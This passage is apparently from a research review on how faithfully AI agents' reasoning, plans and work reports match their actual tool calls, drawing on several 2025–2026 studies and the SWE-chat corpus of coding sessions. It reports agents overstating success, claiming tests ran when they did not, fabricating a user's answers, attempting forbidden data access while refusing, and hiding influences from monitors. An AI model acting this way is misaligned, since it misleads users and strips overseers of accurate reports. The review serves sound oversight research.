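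In all 21 of those cases, Qwen3-8B's reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. The job had flipped the same file's lock earlier, and the model seems to have confused the two events. In a rerun, labeling each announcement with its position in the history halved the errors, from 26 to 13. Although the reasoning was wrong, anyone who read it would have known why the agent moved the file.

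A plan written as text can become outdated, just as a note can. The step "move `gamma.log`" may be correct when the agent writes it and forbidden two turns later. An executable plan can avoid this by checking the lock immediately before each move, but only if the planner included the check. CaMeL's failures with missing dates show that planners sometimes omit such checks.

The study used only two small models from one developer, and the swaps tested single decisions. It shows that reasoning can control an agent's actions, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

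### Where poker agents go wrong

An agent can act exactly as it said it would, even when its decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two steps separately in a simulated game of Texas Hold'em. For the most detailed test, the agent wrote four labeled lines before each action:

- Its equity, which is its estimated chance of winning.
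- The pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by what the pot would then contain. Paying 10 to stay in when the pot holds 50 gives 10/60, or about 0.167.
- A rule, which says to fold if the equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.
- Its decision.

The agents' actions almost always matched their stated decisions, conflicting in 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used software to extract the decision from the free-form text, the apparent conflict rate was 26.4 percent for Haiku and 22.0 percent for Gemini. Most of that was extraction error, since the software could pick up "call" from a sentence that mentioned calling before giving "raise" as the decision. Similar errors may explain some reports of unfaithful reasoning.

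The low conflict rates are reassuring but not very informative. To avoid a conflict, the agent only has to write "call" twice in the same response, and it may have chosen the action before writing either one.

More of the problems arose when the agent turned its reasoning into a decision. Haiku's actions differed from a reference strategy in 731 of 1,928 decisions. Some of these differences came from bad estimates of equity, and others were close decisions. In 218 decisions, however, the agent gave a reasonable estimate, stated the rule and then broke it. In one, its equity was 0.42 and the pot odds were 0.167, so the rule required a raise, but the agent called.

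In 217 of the 218 cases, the agent was more cautious than the rule required. If it were simply bad at comparing numbers, it would presumably have made mistakes in both directions. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these cases from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the rule in only about 3 percent of decisions.

Wang describes this as the agent failing to follow its own rule, but the prompt supplied the rule word for word. The rule is also simplified, and a sensible player might ignore it. In the example above, the agent explained that its hand had "marginal strength against multiple opponents", which is probably closer to its real reason than anything in the first three lines. The form had no field for this explanation, so it appeared only in the free text after the decision.

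### When the answer survives a contradiction

Khanzadeh's *Project Ariadne* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion than the file-lock study. It starts with a GPT-4o agent's answer to a question, reverses the logic of the first reasoning step and lets the agent continue from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rates how similar the new answer *a*\* is to the original answer *a*. The faithfulness score is

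φ = 1 − S(*a*, *a*\*),

where S is the similarity, from 0 to 1. If the answer stays nearly the same despite a substantial edit, the case counts as a violation.

The violation rate was 92 percent for general knowledge, 96 percent for science and 20 percent for mathematics. In one case, the edited first step denied that humans cause climate change, but the final answer was almost identical to the original, with a similarity of 0.97.

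These numbers are weak evidence that the written reasoning had no effect on the agent's answers. The agent rewrote all the later steps after the edit, so it could notice and correct the false statement, and Khanzadeh reports that it often did. An agent that writes "the first step is wrong, because..." and then gives the right answer may be following its reasoning. The file-lock experiment avoided this problem by replacing all of the reasoning and having the model write only the command.

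The sample is also unclear. The study describes a set of 500 questions but reports an audit of 30 reasoning traces, and 30 traces cannot be split into three groups that give those three percentages. Using a model as the judge adds uncertainty, because two long answers can be very similar overall and still differ on the point that matters.

The difference between factual questions and mathematics may still be real, because a model that can recall a fact has little need to derive it. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) measured the influence of reasoning by altering a model's internal activations, so it didn't need a judge to compare answers. In a pilot, the reasoning had almost no influence on many question-answering items, but its influence reached 0.56 on some logic problems, on a scale where 0 means the model bypassed the reasoning completely.

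A NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, proposes a test closer to agents' work. It keeps the evidence from the tools fixed and compares how well that evidence supports answers that follow ordinary reasoning, edited reasoning or no reasoning. This would show whether writing the reasoning makes answers better supported, which is useful to know when training agents. The test could miss some of the reasoning's influence, since an edit might lead the agent from one supported answer to another. Using a model to judge the support would also bring back one of *Ariadne*'s problems.

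### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

These experiments all test whether the reasoning affects what comes after it. Other studies test whether it mentions what came before it, usually by adding a hint to a question and, when the model's answer follows the hint, checking whether its reasoning says so. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 and found that models mentioned the hints they used in fewer than 20 percent of cases, as cited in *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026).

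Those hints came from the user, but agents also get much of their information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source matters. The study gave 15 open models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views or level of expertise. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some versions stated the preference directly, while in others the model had to infer it from raw emails, messages or notes.

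In one example, a user is preparing to speak at a county meeting about resettling 200 Afghan refugees and asks which arguments to mention. A tool returns the user's past messages, which are sympathetic to refugees. In its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B writes that the answer should be balanced and never mentions the user's views. But its answer is a guide to arguing for resettlement, including a speech that urges the board to vote yes.

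The main measures were:

- The cue-following rate (CFR), which is the share of answers that follow the preference.
- The verbalized commitment rate (VCR), which is the share of those answers where the reasoning states an intention to tailor the response to the preference.
- The unverbalized adoption rate, which is CFR × (1 − VCR), or the share of all answers that follow the preference without the reasoning saying so.

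If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions this in 60 percent of those, the unverbalized adoption rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

This rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models. Models also stated their intention less often when they had to infer the preference. The comparison included only questions on which the model took no firm side without the evidence, so its existing opinions are unlikely to explain the results.

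The standard for disclosure is fairly strict, because reasoning must state an intention to act on a preference, not just mention it. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the reasoning, and using a second model as the judge gave higher disclosure rates but the same main differences. Gema and colleagues can't explain why the source matters. Models may have learned to discuss what users tell them more explicitly than what tools return.

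The experimenters also wrote the tool call themselves, and each model gave only one response. The tasks probably required little reasoning, so the models could tailor their answers without writing out their reasoning. Disclosure might be better in longer tasks where the model has to work out how to use what it found.

The omissions affected monitoring too. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73 at detecting tailored answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning improved its score slightly when the preference came from the user, but not detectably when the preference came from a tool. In OpenAI's tests, access to reasoning usually helped monitors substantially, so the benefit seems to depend a lot on what the monitor is looking for.

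### Refusals that come with forbidden calls

Cartagena and Teixeira compared agents' final messages with their tool calls. They asked agents running on six models for data the agents weren't supposed to access, such as patient records. Many of the requests used known tricks for getting around safety training. They counted a run as a "GAP" case if the agent attempted a forbidden call but its final message contained a refusal and no private data.

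Agents produced 219 GAP cases, in about 5 percent of runs, even when the prompt told them to check that each action was authorized. Nearly half were in legal scenarios. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused.

The paper says these agents refuse and act simultaneously, but it scored refusals only in the final message, after all the calls had finished. An agent may have retrieved the records, recognized what they were and then declined to share them. In a third of the runs, the harness also blocked forbidden calls, so an agent whose call had just failed could truthfully say it couldn't provide the data. Some GAP cases are therefore less contradictory than they sound. A user who reads "I can't access those records" may still wrongly believe the agent never tried.

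The agents' reasoning was sometimes more informative than their final messages. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning explained a poor decision well. The model recognized an attempted manipulation and resolved not to bypass any security measures. It then decided that it could use the tools normally and "let the access controls handle" permissions, and requested four production passwords and keys.

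### Why these results are compatible

An agent can follow its reasoning closely even when that reasoning omits part of what shaped it. The omitted influence can still affect the action entirely through the reasoning. In the notation for mediators, the file-lock swaps test whether the record M affects the action Y. The hint and preference studies test whether M mentions the part of the input X that influenced it.

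The refugee example may have worked this way. The model's reasoning never mentions the user's past messages, but its list of arguments includes "evidence from other places like Cleveland". One of those messages was about refugees who had started businesses in Cleveland. The model might have thought of Cleveland anyway, since the question was about Ohio, but the message could well have shaped the list and, through it, the answer.

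*Thought Branches* (2025) found more systematic evidence of this kind of influence. Hints that changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning had a subtle, cumulative effect on that reasoning, which persisted even after the researchers removed the hint. The reasoning can be biased toward the hinted answer even if every sentence in it is true.

An agent that passes a swap test may therefore still leave out an important influence, deliberately or not. An agent that doesn't mention a hint may also still act on every step it writes.

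### What a field or a log would catch

Typed fields and logs would catch different failures from these experiments:

| Failure | Typed field | Tool-call log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly concludes that a file is unlocked | Yes, if it states the lock and software tracks the true value | Yes, if software replays the events |
| The agent states a rule and then breaks it | Yes, if the inputs, rule and decision have their own fields | No |
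| The agent follows a preference from a tool result without saying so | Probably not | Shows only that the agent received it |
| The agent refuses after attempting a forbidden call | No | Yes |

In the first two cases, software can prevent the mistake as well as detect it. Code that replays the file-lock history recovers every lock exactly, so a harness could block the move. A poker program could likewise compute the decision from the equity and pot odds. But computing the decision would also prevent the agent from ignoring the rule when it had a good reason to.

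An omitted preference is the hardest failure to catch because, even if a designer required a field for everything that influenced a decision, the model would still choose what to put in it. In the closest test, Gema and colleagues prompted models to name the source of all relevant information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in disclosure between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became worse at disclosing what they had taken from the user.

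A log would show that the agent had read the messages about refugees, but only a rerun without them could show whether they affected what it did. *DataTrace* (2026) describes reruns like this for agents that trace the causes of errors in data. The researchers repeated 17 runs in which the agent had found the right cause and opened at least half of the relevant evidence. This time, they hid that evidence as soon as the agent opened it. The agent's answer changed in only two runs.

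The agents may have reached the same answer using other evidence, and the pilot did not repeat runs without the change, so it could not measure how much the answers varied by chance. Still, an auditor with only the original logs would probably have assumed that the evidence mattered in all 17.

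## How plans, logs and reports compare in real coding sessions

Most of the experiments so far gave agents artificial tasks. In ordinary work, a developer often gives a coding agent a task, does something else and comes back to a work report. The agent may also have stated a plan, and the harness has logged its tool calls. Several studies from the second half of 2026 compare these records, mostly in real sessions. They show how often the records conflict and which mistakes each record would reveal. The studies can't show why an agent acted as it did, because nobody reran the sessions with a record changed.

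### The SWE-chat corpus

Most of this evidence comes from one public collection of sessions, which Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues introduced in *SWE-chat* (2026). Developers contribute by installing a free tool from Entire.io that saves their prompts, along with the agent's replies and tool calls, in the same public repository as the code. By September 2026, the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with 2 million tool calls.

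These developers are early adopters willing to publish their sessions, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The collection contains no private company code. It also lacks many failures, because it excludes sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work without committing anything. Claude Code accounts for 68.8 percent of the sessions, down from 85 percent in the first release in April.

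In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. In one case, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

### Measuring what a report mentions

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared plans, logs and final reports in the first release, which has 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. To compare prose with tool calls, they turned each record into a sequence of actions, each one of six types, such as read, write and execute. They classified the tool calls with fixed rules and used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to extract the steps from prose plans and the claims from reports.

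For a plan P, a log L and a report R, they define

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Omission = 1 − (number of actions in L that a claim in R refers to) / |L|.

|P| is the number of steps in the plan, and |L| the number of actions in the log. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose an agent plans to read a parser, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits the parser, reads it again and makes another edit, but never runs the tests. It then reports, "I fixed the parser and ran the tests." The three records are:

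```
plan:    read, write, execute
log:     read, read, write, read, write
report:  write, execute
```

The longest sequence the plan and the log share is "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The claim about the fix matches one of the five logged actions and the claim about the tests matches none, so omission is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, which means that reports referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its average F1 score was 0.20. (F1 combines the share of listed items that are right with the share of true items that the list contains, and 1 is perfect.)

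The one-in-eleven figure makes the reports look less complete than they are. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. If a report says "I updated all twelve handlers", the method counts one edit as reported and the other eleven as omitted. Readers also wouldn't want a report to mention every file the agent opened.

Incomplete reports mostly don't go with bad work. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a developer can't use a report's completeness to decide which sessions need a closer look.

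### What an unenforced plan is worth

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents skipped 27.7 percent of their planned steps. Agents probably departed from their plans more than this, because the method compares only types of action. If an agent planned to edit the parser and edited the display code instead, its log would still contain the planned "write". The harness didn't run these plans as programs, so the agents were free to ignore them.

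How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95 percent confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Later changes are a rough measure of quality, since developers also rewrite good code. Still, the result would make sense if agents often had good reasons to change course, such as finding that the bug was in a different file. An auditor who treats every departure as a warning will probably get many false alarms.

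It is also often unclear which text is the plan, because some agents keep a task list through a dedicated tool and also describe their next steps in prose. In the 535 sessions with both, the two agreed with an average F1 of only 0.275. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich explain that an agent typically writes the task list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose plan later, when it has read some code. Both may describe the work well, but an agent can follow one and depart from the other. The study combined them because there was no better reason to treat one as the plan than the other.

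The extraction of plan steps was imperfect too. In a manual check of 171 extracted steps, 33 were not things the agent had said it intended to do. Some of these came from passages where the agent was describing a fix or somebody else's plan.

Plans seem to be more useful before the work starts. Claude Code has a planning-only mode, which the agent leaves by making a particular tool call. That call makes up about 0.1 percent of all tool calls in SWE-chat, but 14.7 percent of the last calls before a user interrupted the agent. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often read the finished plan and redirect the agent before it changes any code. A plan can help a user in this way even if the agent would not have followed it closely.

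### Do reports drift toward the plan?

A report written after a change of plan could describe either what the agent did or what it had meant to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure this with what they call a repair index:

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

The index is positive if the report resembles the plan more than the log. In the parser example, both claims in the report match the plan but only one matches the log, so the index is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

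Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). The median was negative when agents had followed their plans exactly, but when they had departed furthest, the reports resembled the abandoned plan more than the log. If this is right, reports are least reliable when agents have departed furthest from their plans, which is when users most need an accurate report.

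The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formulas produce some of it. If the log contains the whole plan in order, then any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and the index can't be positive. The index can never exceed divergence × |P| / |R|, a limit that rises with divergence whatever the agent writes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, which barely changed the result, but controlling for length doesn't remove the limit. Repeating the calculation with plans from unrelated sessions would show how much of the correlation comes from the formulas.

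Some reports described work that hadn't happened. In one, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent wrote that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push. Running tests and pushing code are common last steps in a plan, so an agent might well report them from habit. The study doesn't specify whether these agents had planned those steps.

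The study couldn't establish how common unsupported claims are. Where simple rules couldn't match a claim to an action, Haiku 4.5 judged whether the log supported it. On 99 of these claims, its verdicts agreed with hand coding 56 percent of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model accepted 67 percent of the claims, compared with 36 percent in the hand coding, and a checker this lenient limits the usefulness of even an accurate log. Because agreement was so low, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35.3 percent unsupported claims.

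### What unfaithful reports get wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied false claims more closely. They started with SWE-chat cases in which a user challenged a claim in a report and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, and a few belong to more than one:

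| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", when the changes had gone to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A count of 14 open to-do items, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A guess about why audio was silent, stated as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", from a health check on the old version |

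In the "Done" case, the agent had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch. But the user's pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project) tracked a branch in a contributor's copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to the main repository. The agent had done all the work in the log, but the pull request hadn't changed.

Users who noticed a problem spent an average of 4.3 further turns on it (median 3), and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes (median 5.6). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 percent in a random sample from other sessions. Some of this difference probably comes from the broken software, which would have annoyed users even if the agent had reported it honestly.

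To find out how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of sessions and examined one report from each. One researcher checked the report's claims against the conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. Yang and colleagues caution against treating this rate as an estimate for the whole corpus. The true rate in the sample may be higher, because claims they couldn't resolve did not count as unfaithful.

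### What a log can correct

Checking the log can directly refute a false claim that the agent ran tests, or a wrong count if the agent listed the items. Receipts would make such checks automatic. But only about a fifth of the claims in the table, those in the "observations" and "evidence" categories, are mainly mistakes about what the records contain. In most of the others, the agent did real work and then claimed too much for it.

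For example, one agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a simple stand-in for the program that would load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. A receipt for the test would have been valid, because the agent's mistake was inferring from the test that the plugin would work in the real program.

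Catching this kind of mistake takes judgment about what the evidence supports. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the full record of the work that preceded it, but not the user's later complaints. It splits the report into claims and checks each one for the problems the researchers had found in the earlier cases. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

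On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims) of 93.06 percent, compared with 80.42 percent for the baseline. The paper's other figures imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector found roughly 420 of these and raised about 40 false alarms, while the baseline found roughly 290 and raised about 80.

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this and the baseline didn't. In one of its false alarms, FaithDetector flagged a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent had never checked that the file existed.

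Claim checking has evidently become much more practical than the failed check with Haiku 4.5 suggested, although the two studies used different claims and methods. The result may somewhat overstate FaithDetector's performance, because the same team developed its categories and labeled the test reports. The team warns that its labels may share FaithDetector's errors.

Some disputes remain even with the full record. Yang and colleagues first collected 395 admitted problems but couldn't classify 56 of them because the records didn't establish the state of the work. The agents' explanations were hard to verify for a similar reason. The agent with the silent audio problem blamed one component, replaced it and got the program to build. Neither the successful build nor a complete list of the agent's calls shows what caused the silence. Finding the cause would require testing the components separately.

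### Problems the report never mentions

A report can also mislead without making any false claim. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was fixing a bug in Django, a popular web framework. The agent found that on some websites, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other device instead of logging it out. Its reports didn't explain when this would happen, but they contained no false statement for a checker to flag.

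Xu and colleagues measured how much of this kind of information reaches the reader. They used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs that people have checked for use as tests, and not SWE-chat. Agents worked in four stages: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a model wrote questions about facts in the agent's record, such as failed attempts, decisions and risks. Another copy of the model then tried to answer all 4,799 questions from different material:

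| Material | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

When asked, the agents answered 93.6 percent of questions correctly, so anyone who knew what to ask could get the information. The gap between the reports and the full record was still 35 points at the end of the 30 tasks where the fix passed hidden tests.

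Some of that gap is expected, because the questions were drawn from the full record and many concerned details that a user wouldn't need. But the gap was about as large, at 36 points, for a sample of questions that two models both rated as relevant to a supervisor. The 19-point gap between the terminal text and the full record suggests that an auditor who kept only the on-screen text would lose some information. The comparison doesn't show how much of that information was in the agent's reasoning.

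Two people also examined a sample of facts that the reader couldn't recover from the reports. Both estimated that more than half of the gap came from facts the reports mentioned in too little detail. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program but didn't say that the agent had written two scripts or what each did. Merely mentioning the missing facts did not improve the answers, but adding evidence did. Counts of mentioned actions, like those in the study of plans and reports, can therefore overstate how much a reader learns.

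Reports can be improved without making them longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, the share of correct answers rose from 67 to about 75 percent on the stages tested. The rewritten reports still left out much of the information.

### Claims that match the log but not the request

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a harder kind of delegation, in which coding agents had to build or improve other agents. When the task was to build a new agent, they gave the coding agent a written requirement and two example cases, then tested the finished agent on cases the coding agent hadn't seen.

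In 6 of 42 final reports on new agents, the builders claimed completions that their own records contradicted. They did the same in 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an agent's score. All nine reports described the work as complete. The records contradicted none of the reports in which builders admitted partial failure, which suggests that users can trust an agent somewhat more when it admits a problem.

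The other 52 reports didn't necessarily show how good the work was. In eleven runs, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the cases the builder could see, but these agents averaged only 9.9 on the unseen cases. A report that "both example cases pass" would have matched the log even though the agent hardly worked. To catch this, someone has to test the result against the original requirement.

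The agents the builders delivered also made false claims. In a third group of tasks, builders added features to existing agents, and 33 runs produced something to test. In 13 of those, the modified agent reported outcomes that contradicted its own logs or stored data. One agent meant to update documentation reported that its run was complete, although four of its five required types of output were empty in every test.

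### Why 37 percent and 1.8 percent don't conflict

Transluce's estimate for SWE-chat seems much more reassuring. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe overselling in 1.8 percent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. An agent oversells when it gives the user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence supports.

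Most of the difference from 37 percent comes from counting only severe overselling. Under Zhang's rubric, which a model applied to each session, overselling is severe only if it had serious consequences or was flagrant. Serious consequences include untested code going live under a false assurance. Flagrant cases include invented evidence and claims the agent knew were false, as shown by its own reasoning. A second model then reviewed every severe verdict and could overturn it.

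In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the answers and saved them in a file as the user's decisions. In another case, which counted as overselling but not as severe, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The user could check that claim by glancing at the page.

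Counting every case, Zhang found overselling in 34.7 percent of the SWE-chat sessions, which is close to the 37.24 percent of reports with an unfaithful claim:

| Study | Unit | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One work report | At least one false or unsupported claim about the work | 37.24% |
| Zhang | A whole session | Any overselling | 34.7% |
| Zhang | A whole session | Severe overselling | 1.8% |

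The first two figures are close partly by luck. The rubric considers all the messages in a session, which gives an agent more chances to oversell, but it excludes errors that wouldn't affect what a user does next. The study of reports also counts faulty technical explanations. People labeled the reports, and a model labeled the sessions. Even so, both studies suggest that unsupported claims are common in SWE-chat, and Zhang's adds that few of them are severe by a strict standard.

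The rate of any overselling in Transluce's own sessions was only 5.7 percent. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or the users, and the study can't separate their effects. Most of the SWE-chat sessions it examined used Claude Opus 4.6, now an old model. Rates for other models ranged from 17 to 62 percent, but the models did different work, and two of them had fewer than 50 sessions.

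### One main tool and one kind of work

Three of these five studies draw on SWE-chat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across independent data would be. For example, if Claude Code's instructions encourage cheerful summaries, all three studies would be affected. The SWE-bench and AgentSWE results show that agents also leave things out of their reports or overclaim in other settings, though these settings also involve coding tasks.

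Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to extend their comparison to other kinds of work, using two collections of records from agents operating computers and phones. One contained actions and screen coordinates but nothing the agent had written, and they didn't process the other in time.

Agents' reports are probably easier to check in coding than in many other kinds of work. A log can show whether the agent ran the tests and which version it deployed, and a reviewer can inspect the code. If an agent reports that it has "reviewed the relevant literature" or that a customer "seemed satisfied", the log may show which pages it opened or what the customer wrote, but there is often no equivalent of a software test to check the claim.

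None of these field studies examined agents that had to attach a typed reason to each tool call, and they also provide little evidence about free-form reasoning. In the first release of SWE-chat, only 11.5 percent of sessions contained any of the agent's reasoning, and a typical entry was 40 characters long, probably because the tools saved summaries. The September release includes reasoning from more than 6,600 sessions, and researchers could compare it with the logs and reports.
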